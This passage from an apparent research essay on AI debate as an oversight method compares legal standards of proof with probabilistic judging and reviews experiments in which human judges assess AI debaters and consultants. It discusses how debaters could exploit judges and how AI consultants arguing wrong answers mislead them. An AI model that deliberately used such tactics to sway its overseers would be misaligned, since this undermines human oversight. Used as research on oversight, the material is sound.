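The difference affects which debating tactics training would reward. If judges let any bare question suspend an argument, a debater can easily question every source the opponent cites and win on the questions the opponent has no room to answer. If judges ignore unanswered questions, a debater with a biased expert does best to change the subject. A judge who asks whether an honest debater would have replied is harder to exploit with either tactic, but she has to know the word limits and roughly what the debaters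 could have found out.

An experimenter could test how people judge an unanswered objection by showing them the same debate with different explanations for B's silence. Some would read that B had no words left, and others that he had plenty. Judges who suspend an argument until someone answers the objection should reach the same verdict in both conditions, while judges who treat silence as evidence should be harder on B when he had room to reply.

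## From weighed arguments to a verdict

A judge who has weighed every argument and objection still needs a rule for deciding. Suppose she finds the case for corrosion slightly stronger than the case for a design fault. That may be enough to settle a debate about the bridge, but not to convict the maintenance manager of a crime.

Courts have long experience with such rules. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* compares trials with AI debates because in both a human decides the facts after hearing opposing sides. It focuses on rules that keep relevant evidence from jurors when it would probably mislead them, and suggests training AI debaters to avoid the same kinds of argument. The law's rules about how strong a case must be also apply to debate, and philosophers disagree about whether probability theory can explain them.

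### Burdens and standards in Carneades

Lawyers divide the burden of proof in two (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007, *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*). A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on an issue, or they lose the issue before it reaches the jury. A party with the burden of persuasion loses the issue if the jury hears the evidence and remains unconvinced. The two burdens can fall on different sides. For example, a defendant who pleads self-defence may only have to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the court that the defendant did not act in self-defence.

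Carneades handles the burden of production with its three types of premise, which determine who has to support what. It handles the burden of persuasion by giving each claim a proof standard, a test that the arguments must pass before anyone may accept the claim. The program first works out which arguments are defensible, meaning that all their premises hold, and then applies the test to those that remain. Suppose A's strongest defensible argument for corrosion has a weight of 0.6 and B's strongest defensible argument against it has 0.5:

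| Standard | What the claim needs | Is corrosion proved? |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one defensible argument for it | Yes |
| Best argument | A defensible argument for it that outranks every defensible argument against it | Yes |
| Dialectical validity | A defensible argument for it and none against it | No |

The weights are the same in every row, but A wins under the second standard and fails under the third. Under the first, B could prove the design fault too, because each side has a defensible argument. Under the third, neither side can prove anything until it has defeated all the other's arguments. A debate that must produce a winner therefore needs something like the second standard, plus a rule for ties.

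Gordon and colleagues do not claim that these tests match those courts use. In the later version that Walton and colleagues describe, the best-argument test is the "preponderance of the evidence" standard of civil cases. Gordon and Walton's 2009 version also has a "clear and convincing" standard, under which the strongest argument for a claim must exceed a set weight and beat the strongest argument against it by a set margin. With a margin of 0.2, A's 0.6 is not enough against 0.5 but could be enough against 0.3. Rescher's grades are not sufficient for this standard because they only rank, so the difference between two grades has no meaning.

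None of these standards involves adding up the arguments on one side. Walton and colleagues analyse a practice speech by the sophist Antiphon in which prosecutors accuse a man of murdering his old enemy and the enemy's attendant, and argue against four other explanations. Robbers would have taken the victims' cloaks. If a drunken companion had done it, the other guests would have identified him. A quarrel is unlikely because people do not quarrel in a deserted place in the middle of the night. Someone who had mistaken the man for somebody else would not have killed the attendant as well.

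Walton and colleagues write that these points together shift the weight of proof towards the prosecution. But if the points are entered in Carneades as four separate arguments, only the strongest counts. Suppose a probabilistic judge initially believes each of the five explanations to degree 0.2, and each point makes one of the rivals four times less likely relative to the rest. Her belief that the enemy did it rises to only 0.24 after the first point, but to 0.5 after all four. One could enter the four points in Carneades as a single linked argument, but then the audience has to decide how much weight they carry together, without help from the model.

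### A threshold set by the costs of error

On the probabilistic account, the judge ends with a degree of belief and accepts a claim if that belief is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If her degree of belief is p, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of wrongly accepting it. Rejecting the claim has an expected cost of p times the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting is the better choice when p is greater than:

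cost of wrongly accepting / (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The judge who heard the retired engineer's testimony ended with a degree of belief of 0.73 in a design fault. In a debate where both mistakes are equally bad, she should choose the design fault. Now suppose that the county will sue the designers if she does, and that wrongly blaming them is three times as bad as wrongly clearing them. She should then blame them only if her degree of belief is above 0.75. Blaming them has an expected loss of 0.27 × 3 = 0.81, while clearing them has an expected loss of 0.73, so she should clear them, even though her opinion of the engineer and the bridge has not changed.

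Carneades and the probabilistic account both separate weighing arguments from reaching a decision, but only the probabilistic account derives the standard of proof from how harmful errors would be. In Carneades, whoever designs the dialogue chooses a standard to suit its purpose and stage. Gordon and colleagues suggest a weak one for brainstorming, for example. This approach is easier to apply, but it gives the designer no way to work out how much stricter the standard should be when errors become twice as harmful.

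### Two elements at 0.6

The threshold causes a problem when a legal claim has several parts, called elements. A person who sues for an injury may have to prove that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused the injury. Allen and Lively (2004), in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases*, suppose that each element has a probability of 0.6 and that the elements are independent. Each probability is above the usual civil threshold of 0.5, but the probability that both elements are true is only 0.36. If juries found for the plaintiff in many cases like this, and their probabilities were accurate, 64 per cent of those verdicts would be wrong.

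This is known as the conjunction problem or conjunction paradox. It arises because American jury instructions apply the standard to each element. Dale Nance found the instructions ambiguous, since proving "every" element might mean proving all of them together. Allen and Lively reply that under a federal model instruction, jurors must find for the defendant if the plaintiff fails to prove "any" element, and that Florida's courts have consistently required proof of each one. Their reading is the more natural, but the sentence in the federal instruction covers only when a plaintiff loses, not whether she must win if each element meets the standard on its own.

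Rescher's conjunction rule would give the whole claim 0.6, in line with the element-by-element practice. But if elements graded 0.6 are true six times in ten and are independent, the verdicts are still wrong 64 per cent of the time, because errors about the elements add up to errors about the verdict whatever system the jurors use. Allen and Lively make the same objection to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised a new mathematics of induction in response to the paradox.

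The simplest Bayesian reply is to apply the threshold to the whole claim, so the plaintiff loses at 0.36. This minimises the number of wrong verdicts, but it makes claims with many elements hard to prove. Two independent elements would need a probability of about 0.71 each. One model instruction for fraud lists six elements, which would need about 0.89 each if independent. The required probabilities are lower when the elements depend on each other, for instance because they rest on the word of one witness.

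### Comparing whole explanations

Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, defend a third position, relative plausibility. On this theory, jurors compare the plaintiff's explanation of the evidence with the defendant's and choose the better one, rather than comparing each element, or the claim as a whole, with a numerical threshold. A criminal conviction requires a larger advantage than a civil verdict. According to Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, the better explanation is the one that makes more sense, given its coherence, its account of causes, how much of the evidence it covers, and how well separate pieces of evidence converge on it.

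Pardo and Allen use "plausibility" differently from Rescher. Their jurors compare complete explanations, while Rescher ranks single statements, and their theory has no weakest-premise rule. Evidence for one theory therefore does not automatically support the other.

Whether relative plausibility solves the conjunction problem depends on which explanations the jury compares. In Allen and Lively's example there are four possibilities:

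| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The defendant was negligent, and this caused the injury | 0.36 |
| The defendant was negligent, but something else caused the injury | 0.24 |
| The defendant's conduct caused the injury, but was not negligent | 0.24 |
| The defendant was not negligent and did not cause the injury | 0.16 |

The plaintiff's explanation is more probable than any single one of the defendant's three alternatives, so she wins if he has to commit to one of them. If he may claim only that at least one of the three is true, he wins, because the probability of that claim is 0.64. The central square on Rescher's grid was likewise more probable than any other single square but less probable than the others combined.

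Relative plausibility thus explains why a plaintiff can win when two elements each have a probability of 0.6, but it does not reduce the number of wrong verdicts. Schwartz and Sober, in *What is Relative Plausibility?*, also deny that the theory avoids the conjunction problem. *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* finds the problem in both relative plausibility and probabilism, but considers neither seriously inaccurate as a result. It recommends relative plausibility as a model of how jurors process information and probability as a tool for analysing relevance and prejudice.

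Requiring the defendant to choose can be reasonable in an AI debate. If debater B knows the files, the judge learns more from B's best explanation of the closure than from a denial of A's explanation. But B may know that A's explanation is wrong without knowing the right one. Requiring a complete alternative would then reward B for inventing one.

### Whether relative plausibility competes with probability

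Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two theories answer different questions. He borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the method it uses. A system that receives the numbers 5, 6, 1, 8 and 3 and returns 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 is performing the task of sorting, and it could use any of several methods. In Lazic's view, relative plausibility describes a jury's task, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory supplies one method of doing it.

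He starts with the ratio of the two explanations' plausibilities given the evidence. If these plausibilities meet Cox's conditions for consistent reasoning, they can be written as probabilities, and the ratio becomes the posterior odds of one explanation against the other. Gelbach (2019) had already argued in *It's all relative* that relative plausibility is a good description of what juries do and is consistent with Bayesian methods.

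Lazic's conclusion follows if people who compare explanations accept Cox's conditions. Rescher's system breaks at least two of those conditions, so comparing explanations by his rules would not produce posterior odds. Lazic challenges sceptics to write a program that reasons by relative plausibility. Carneades doesn't exactly meet that challenge, because it compares arguments rather than explanations, but it shows that a program can reach comparative verdicts without probabilities.

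Lazic's reply to the conjunction problem is weaker. For two elements at 0.7 each, he multiplies the odds on each, (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), to get about 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. This compares the 0.49 probability that both elements are true with the 0.09 probability that neither is, but leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, in which case the defendant should also win. The odds on the whole claim are 0.49 to 0.51, slightly against the plaintiff. Lazic's figure is the right one only if the defendant's explanation denies both elements and the jury may ignore every other possibility. He also argues that the law can set its standard element by element as a matter of policy. That is true, but it doesn't remove the wrong verdicts that Allen and Lively counted.

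Lazic deals better with the complaint that probability theory cannot represent what makes an explanation good. Suppose the prosecution says that one man committed a murder, and the defence says that six unconnected people did it together. The evidence may fit both stories equally well, in which case the likelihood ratio is 1. Lazic would divide the support for the second story by some factor, because that story needs so many unlikely assumptions. A Bayesian could get the same result by giving it a low prior probability.

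Lazic suggests a less orthodox adjustment for missing evidence, such as the body in a murder case. The judge raises the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, a ratio of 16 becomes 4, and a belief that started at 0.5 rises to 0.8 instead of 0.94. Lazic offers this only as one possibility, but it fits poorly with his argument that consistency requires the rules of probability, because Bayes' theorem contains no such power. The judge can already use the theorem to treat the missing body as evidence, by asking how often a body would be missing if there had been a murder and if there had not.

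### The stories jurors build

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the best-known theory of how jurors handle evidence, the story model. In this theory, jurors arrange the evidence into a story with motives, causes and consequences, then choose the verdict that best matches it. In their experiments, mock jurors who watched the same murder trial and reached different verdicts had built different stories about it. When Pennington and Hastie varied the order of the evidence, jurors sided more often with a party whose evidence followed the order of events than with one whose evidence came witness by witness.

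The effect of order is a problem for both main accounts as descriptions of jurors, because multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same result in any order, and so does taking minimums and maximums. Either account could still be right about how jurors combine what they have understood, if the evidence was harder to follow when it came witness by witness. But the order effect does show that a judge's verdict can depend on how easily the arguments fit into one story.

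The story model does not show that jurors choose between two stories in the way relative plausibility requires. A juror could build one story and ask whether it is probable enough. In *Thin empirics*, Simon (2019) tends to agree that relative plausibility best describes legal proof, but he objects that Allen and Pardo present no data or testable hypotheses, and that the story model cannot make up for this.

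Lazic goes further and says that studies of jurors cannot decide between relative plausibility and probability, since one describes a task and the other a method. But in his own analogy, numbers returned in the wrong order are evidence that a system is not sorting them. Similarly, verdicts that change with the order of the evidence, or that are unaffected by strong independent support, would be evidence that jurors are not comparing posterior odds. Experiments can also compare methods, such as the weakest-premise rule and multiplication.

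### What a bare verdict can reveal

When a judge has to choose between two answers, her choice shows only which side weighed more with her. She gives the same verdict for corrosion whether she rated it at 0.51 or 0.99. Her verdict helps identify her method only if the methods would pick different winners. They do with some linked arguments and when several weaker sources oppose one stronger source, but in most debates they would pick the same winner.

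Recording judges' confidence makes more cases useful, including the test that varies the number of premises. Suppose A's argument has either two or five independent premises, each at 0.9, and B's only argument is worth 0.3. A should win both versions under either rule, but judges who multiply should be less confident with five premises, since the product falls from 0.81 to 0.59.

The change in confidence between the two versions is more informative than either rating alone. A judge who ranks claims has no probability to report, and nobody knows how she would convert a high grade into a number from 0 to 100. A rating of 80 could mean a probability of 0.8 or the second of five grades. Whatever her numbers mean, they should stay about the same if she judges an argument by its weakest premise and the versions differ only in their number of equally plausible premises.

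When an experimenter has verdicts from many judges but no confidence ratings, the share who choose A can partly replace the ratings. Suppose each judge misjudges the strength of A's case by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and chooses A if the estimate is above 0.5. Among judges who multiply, about 94 per cent would choose A when there are two premises and 67 per cent when there are five. Among judges who follow the weakest premise, about 98 per cent would choose A in both versions. This comparison works only if judges' errors are about the same size in both versions. A longer argument may be more confusing, and the larger errors would push the share towards half even if judges did not multiply.

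Verdicts are harder to interpret when the judge can accept or reject a single answer, as in consultancy. She may reject it because she found the argument weak, or because she found it fairly strong but was afraid of accepting a wrong answer. If her degree of belief is 0.7, she accepts the answer when her threshold is 0.5 and rejects it when her threshold is 0.8. Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to accept a bad answer in training than to reject a good one, and a judge who has been told so should set her threshold above 0.5. An experimenter studying how she weighs arguments should therefore tell her how bad each mistake is, or ask for her degree of belief and apply the threshold afterwards.

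## What the judge believed before the debate

Two judges can hear the same debate, apply the same threshold and still disagree because they started with different opinions. On the probabilistic account, an argument multiplies a judge's odds by its likelihood ratio, whatever those odds were. Suppose two judges of the bridge debate agree that an argument for corrosion has a ratio of 3. The argument raises one judge's degree of belief in corrosion from 0.3 to 0.56 and the other's from 0.7 to 0.88. Only the first judge changes her verdict. Two more independent arguments of the same strength would take them to 0.92 and 0.98, so starting points matter less as evidence accumulates.

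A presumption stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Rescher counts common knowledge as a source, so a judge's idea that old bridges rust can enter the debate as a claim with a grade of, say, 0.6. If B's argument for a design fault has a grade of 0.5, the presumption survives, and a second argument at 0.5 makes no difference. If B finds one at 0.8, the judge drops the presumption. A probabilistic judge who starts at 0.6 lowers that probability with each such argument. Two independent arguments for a design fault, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, take her to 0.55 and then to 0.49, so together they change her verdict, although neither would alone.

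To tell whether a judge's belief changed abruptly or gradually, an experimenter needs that judge's confidence before and after the argument. The verdict isn't enough, because a choice between two answers changes all at once even if confidence changes gradually. Averaging verdicts over many judges doesn't solve the problem. If judges hold presumptions of different strengths, a stronger argument defeats more of them, so the share of judges who change sides rises smoothly even if each judge changes abruptly.

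### Starting with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues collected such ratings from 507 people for a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for instance that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers grouped participants by whether this answer was right or wrong. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them.

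The wrong general belief makes the wrong specific statement easier to accept, but the two answers matched only 67 per cent of the time. Participants then saw a debate or took part in a consultancy about the specific statements and answered again. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of up to 100 words each and did not know what the judge believed.

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Went from right to wrong | Went from wrong to right |
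|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 4.4% | 28.9% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |

The gain across all debate judges was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests). The gains within each belief group were not significant, and neither was any change in accuracy under consultancy.

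Judges with the wrong general belief gained almost three times as many points as the others, but they also had more wrong answers to correct. Of the 36 who began with the wrong specific answer, 13 (36 per cent) switched to the right one. In the group with the right general belief, 6 of 18 (33 per cent) did. These results give no sign that a wrong general belief made judges resist correction, though the numbers are small. Even after the debate, fewer than half of the judges with the wrong general belief answered correctly.

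The comparison with consultancy is weaker than the two "before and after" results suggest. The debate judges happened to start ten points lower, so the final gap was only 8.9 points, too small for a simple test to distinguish from chance with so few judges. But the low start doesn't explain the whole gain. If judges had switched at random, right and wrong answers would have changed at the same rate. In debates, judges changed 35 per cent of their wrong answers and 11 per cent of their right ones, while in consultancies they changed 41 per cent of the wrong answers and 44 per cent of the right ones.

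Another 89 judges read a debate and then answered a question on a different subtopic. For example, a judge who read about the ban on supersonic flights might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These judges were right 50.6 per cent of the time before the debate and 58.4 per cent afterwards, and the later score was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because 58.4 per cent is close to the 57.6 per cent accuracy of judges who answered the debated question. But the confidence interval for the difference between these two figures runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data are also compatible with a large loss.

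### Confidence before and after

Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised confidence from 58.2 to 67.9 and also made them more accurate. Both increases in confidence were significant. An overseer could use confidence ratings to decide which verdicts to trust. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61.3 per cent were right. This rose to 74 per cent among judges with a confidence of at least 75, and to 75 per cent among those at 85 or above. The cut-off of 85 kept only 27.6 per cent of the judgements.

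Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than confident ones, but the difference was not significant. Both probabilistic models and plausible reasoning would predict such a difference. In a probabilistic model, an argument with a likelihood ratio of 3 against a judge's wrong answer lowers her confidence from 0.6 to 0.33, which changes her verdict, but if she starts at 0.8 she drops only to 0.57 and keeps it. In plausible reasoning, a presumption with a higher grade is harder to defeat.

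The AI judges in the same paper benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's did not change significantly, and three small open models all became less accurate, one of them significantly.

### Panels of judges

Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy for judges' errors, provided that the jurors do not share the same bias. To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 artificial panels of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of panels before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it, a significant gain. When they weighted the votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, so weighting added only two correct panels after the debate.

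Some of the gain comes from majority voting. Accuracy rose by 13 points among the 216 individuals and by 19 among panels. If three independent judges each have a 45% chance of being right, their majority has a 42.5% chance; if each has a 58% chance, the majority has a 62% chance. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right, so a debate that raises judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it looks more effective when they vote.

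Voting also preserved errors that most members of a panel shared. When most members began with the wrong general belief, the majority was right after the debate only 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent in the other panels.

Discussion did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, judges read a debate, answered, and then talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. (The voting panels include some of these judges, but only their answers from before the discussion.) Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent after the debate, which was not significant after correction, and was 62.2 per cent after the discussion. Their confidence still rose another five points during the discussion. When one person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent,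 which was also not significant.

After voting, 62.5 per cent of panels were right, and after discussion, 62.2 per cent of individuals were, so these results do not show that voting produces better final verdicts. Voting shows the larger gain because the panels' majorities started lower. But voting takes less effort than discussion, and it does not make anyone more confident without reason.

The two accounts give different results when judges' votes are combined, as they do when several weaker sources oppose a stronger one. If one judge is 0.9 sure and ten who disagree are each 0.6 sure, the one judge prevails under Rescher's ranking, but the ten prevail under the probabilistic account if their evidence is independent. Neither calculation suits a real panel very well, because its members have all read the same debate.

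### Claims on which people already hold strong views

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject people feel more strongly about than mirror-image molecules. From a pool of 650 people, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o served as debaters and consultants and could cite sources. Each session had three rounds. Judges could question the debaters in every round, but the consultant only in the first. They ran 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, and the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

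| Judges | Debate: right before and after | Consultancy: right before and after | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate improved on the first answers of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points, while consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points worse and sceptics 5 points better. The abstract presents debate's leads over consultancy, 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, as if they were improvements over those first answers. According to the paper's text, the lead among sceptics was not significant (p = 0.2). A figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the same group, but a gap of 4.7 points in about 220 sessions per condition fits the text better. A statistical model also found no significant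 evidence that prior views mattered more under consultancy than under debate (p = 0.13).

Sceptics and mainstream judges were almost equally accurate before the debate, so their general views about COVID-19 had little effect on how often they were right about these claims. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about judges whose prior views point to the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues' groups were much further apart before the debate, at 61.7 and 20.0 per cent.

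In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser often changed the judge's mind. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched in 75 per cent of sessions if the consultant was right and in 51 per cent if the consultant was wrong. Judges could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to make up for the harm done by the bad ones, because when a judge's first answer is right more often than not, most consultants who argue against it are wrong.

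Judges also abandoned a wrong answer in 19 per cent of the sessions in which they already believed it and heard a consultant defend it. The strongest-argument rule can't explain this, because under that rule adding a weak argument never lowers a claim's plausibility. A probabilistic judge may take a poor defence from a capable speaker as a sign that no better one exists.

Debate judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it in 61.5 per cent of cases when their initial confidence was 40 or below, 50 per cent when it was between 40 and 70, and 33.3 per cent when it was above 70. One would expect this pattern if judges gave more weight to their prior beliefs when they were more confident in them, but also if confident judges were mistaken mainly about the hardest claims.

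There is some evidence here that judges change their beliefs by degrees. The judge's confidence moved towards the truth in about 60 per cent of debate sessions, but judges changed their answer in only 24 to 28 per cent. So in at least 30 per cent of sessions, the debate moved the judge towards the truth without changing her answer. A simple presumption either stands or is overturned, so it would not have changed in those sessions. A defender of presumptions could say that the judge had raised or lowered the presumption's grade, but would then need a rule for how much a losing argument lowers the grade of a claim that survives it.

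Debate also left judges with more realistic confidence than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

### What judges believe about the AI system

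Judges have opinions about the speaker as well as the subject. A person hired to check a powerful AI system may assume that it is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", then tested whether simple forms of help stopped them from trusting it too much.

The first study had 192 participants, who each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a probability, talked with the model, and gave another. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, as in a short debate. Participants got 71 per cent of their final answers right, significantly worse than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting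 the model's original answer.

Recchia and colleagues report changes in log-odds, which can be converted into the factor by which participants multiplied their odds on the model's original answer. On average this factor was 4.5 when that answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. A source that is right 75 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it was reasonable to trust the model about this much. Participants also noticed something in the conversations that made them trust wrong answers less. But part of this was luck, because the model itself switched to the right answer in 20 of the 72 conversations in which its original answer was wrong and the participant reached the right one.

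Reading arguments for both sides reduced the average factor from 5.0 to 2.9. It did not improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model's original answer was wrong. Participants who read both sides had a worse average Brier score, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

The second study gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, stated a new probability, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it. Ten people who researched the questions without any AI answer also averaged 73 per cent.

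People who combine two useful sources should usually do better than with either one alone. Suppose research gives 95 per cent accuracy on half of the questions and is nearly useless on the rest, at 51 per cent. Research alone would give 73 per cent accuracy overall. Using the model's answers for the second half would raise this to 85 per cent, if the model did equally well on both halves. The participants' failure to improve suggests that they did not know when to trust their research, or that both sources failed on the same questions.

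After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A judge could produce this result while applying Bayes' theorem correctly to bad estimates. Suppose she is 0.75 sure of the model's answer and looks for a web page that supports something in it. She estimates her chance of finding one at 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. Finding one raises her confidence to 0.86, and finding none lowers it to 0.5. But wrong answers contain many true statements, so her chance may be 0.8 either way. Her average confidence over many wrong answers would then rise from 0.75 to 0.79.

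If her estimates had been accurate, her average confidence in wrong answers would have fallen to 0.64. In general, when a Bayesian's likelihoods match the facts, new evidence lowers her average belief in false claims, though it can raise her belief in a particular one. The second study is therefore evidence of error, unless the questions were unusually misleading. It does not show whether people combined evidence by the wrong rule or misjudged its strength.

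Hiding the AI's answer from the judge would not always stop it from influencing the judge before the debate. If the question is whether the AI system is safe, the judge can guess what it will answer. Recchia and colleagues call the influence of this expected answer an implicit consultancy effect.

### Low ratings for unwelcome arguments

People also rate arguments more highly when they agree with the conclusion. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked participants how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and then had them rate one argument for each claim. The arguments were good or bad in two experiments, and good, internally inconsistent, or based on an appeal to authority in a third. Participants rated the good arguments highest in all three, but belief in the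 claim had a larger maximum effect on the ratings than the quality of the argument did. In the first experiment, the effect of belief was about three times as large, according to PsyPost's *people struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

A judge's prior belief can affect their rating of an argument's quality for good reasons, even though this looks like a failure to separate the argument's strength from its conclusion, which Bayesian judges should be able to do. Someone who accepts a conclusion often accepts the premises too, and an argument with true premises is better than one with false premises. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, by Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, makes a related point about deductive arguments: psychologists have traditionally contrasted reasoning by logic with being swayed by belief, but probabilistic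 theories of reasoning do not need that contrast.

A judge may also reasonably distrust a speaker who says improbable things. Consider again the witness who has a 0.5 chance of always telling the truth and otherwise answers at random. She says yes to two judges, one of whom doubts the claim while the other believes it:

| | Judge who doubts the claim | Judge who believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
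| Belief in the claim before | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Belief in the claim after | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Chance that the witness is reliable, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the witness is reliable, after | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Both judges multiply their odds on the claim by 3, so neither treats the testimony unfairly. But they would rate the witness very differently if an experimenter asked how good she was, and they would give different weight to her next statement. If she says yes to a second, unrelated question, her answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 for the doubter and 4.6 for the believer.

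A Bayesian judge could therefore give ratings like those that Deans-Browne and Singmann collected. But somebody who dislikes a conclusion and invents a reason to dismiss the argument would give similar ratings, so the ratings do not show that the participants were Bayesian.

### Opposite shifts from the same evidence

Jern, Chang and Kemp argued in 2014 that two people can hear the same evidence and end up disagreeing more without either being unreasonable, because they can differ about other matters that affect what the evidence means.

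Suppose the county announces that the bridge had no severe corrosion. Two judges agree on how likely this denial would be in each possible situation:

| | Corrosion closed the bridge | A design fault closed it |
|---|---|---|
| The county is honest | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| The county covers things up | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The first judge initially gives the county a 0.9 chance of being honest and corrosion a 0.4 chance. She puts the chance of a denial at 0.18 if there was corrosion and 0.57 if there was a design fault, so the denial lowers her belief in corrosion to 0.17. The second judge initially gives the county a 0.2 chance of being honest and corrosion a 0.6 chance. He puts the chance of a denial at 0.74 if there was corrosion and 0.36 if there was a design fault, so the denial raises his belief in corrosion to 0.76. Both judges apply Bayes' theorem correctly.

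The judges can coherently shift in opposite directions here because they disagree about the county's honesty. If they agreed on how likely the denial was under one hypothesis relative to the other, they would multiply their odds by the same factor and could not shift in opposite directions, however much their prior beliefs about the bridge differed.

Judges with opposing beliefs shifted in the same direction in the human debate experiments, so there are no opposite shifts to explain. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges with right and wrong general beliefs both became more accurate on the question they had answered. So did sceptics and mainstream judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates. Claude Sonnet 4 did shift in opposite directions when the experimenters instructed it to hold a right or wrong general belief, but it may have been playing the role it was given.

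### Telling reasonable doubt from bias

People who already disagree also differ in what they know and whom they trust, so comparing their ratings can't show whether they are defending their side or checking arguments against what they already believe. *Reasoning about climate change* tried to separate these explanations by comparing quick judgements with deliberate ones. If people use careful thought to defend their side, more thinking should push believers and deniers further apart. If they are checking arguments against their existing beliefs, the effect should depend on those beliefs. The paper found no evidence that uniquely supported the first explanation, motivated thinking. It found some support for the second with arguments against climate action or climate science, but deliberation had no significant effect on arguments for the other side, possibly because participants had heard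 them before.

A better test would measure the missing quantities. Before showing the argument, the experimenter could ask each judge how reliable the speaker is, and how likely the speaker would be to make this argument if the conclusion were true and if it were false. Bayes' theorem then predicts how far each judge should move. If a judge moves less than her answers imply for unwelcome arguments but not for welcome ones, she is biased by her own standards. Her answers could be biased too, so the experimenter should also check them against how often such speakers are right.

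The experimenter could also assign the starting beliefs at random. Some judges would learn that corrosion caused 30 per cent of closures of similar bridges, and others that it caused 70 per cent. All of them would then hear that an inspector blames corrosion, together with his record of being right 60 or 75 per cent of the time. A presumption would take its grade from the more common cause. To represent bias, suppose a judge replaces the likelihood ratio of unwelcome testimony with its square root:

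| How the judge uses the testimony | Starts at 0.3, inspector right 60% | Starts at 0.3, inspector right 75% | Starts at 0.7, inspector right 60% | Starts at 0.7, inspector right 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Biased against unwelcome testimony | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Presumption and strongest source | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

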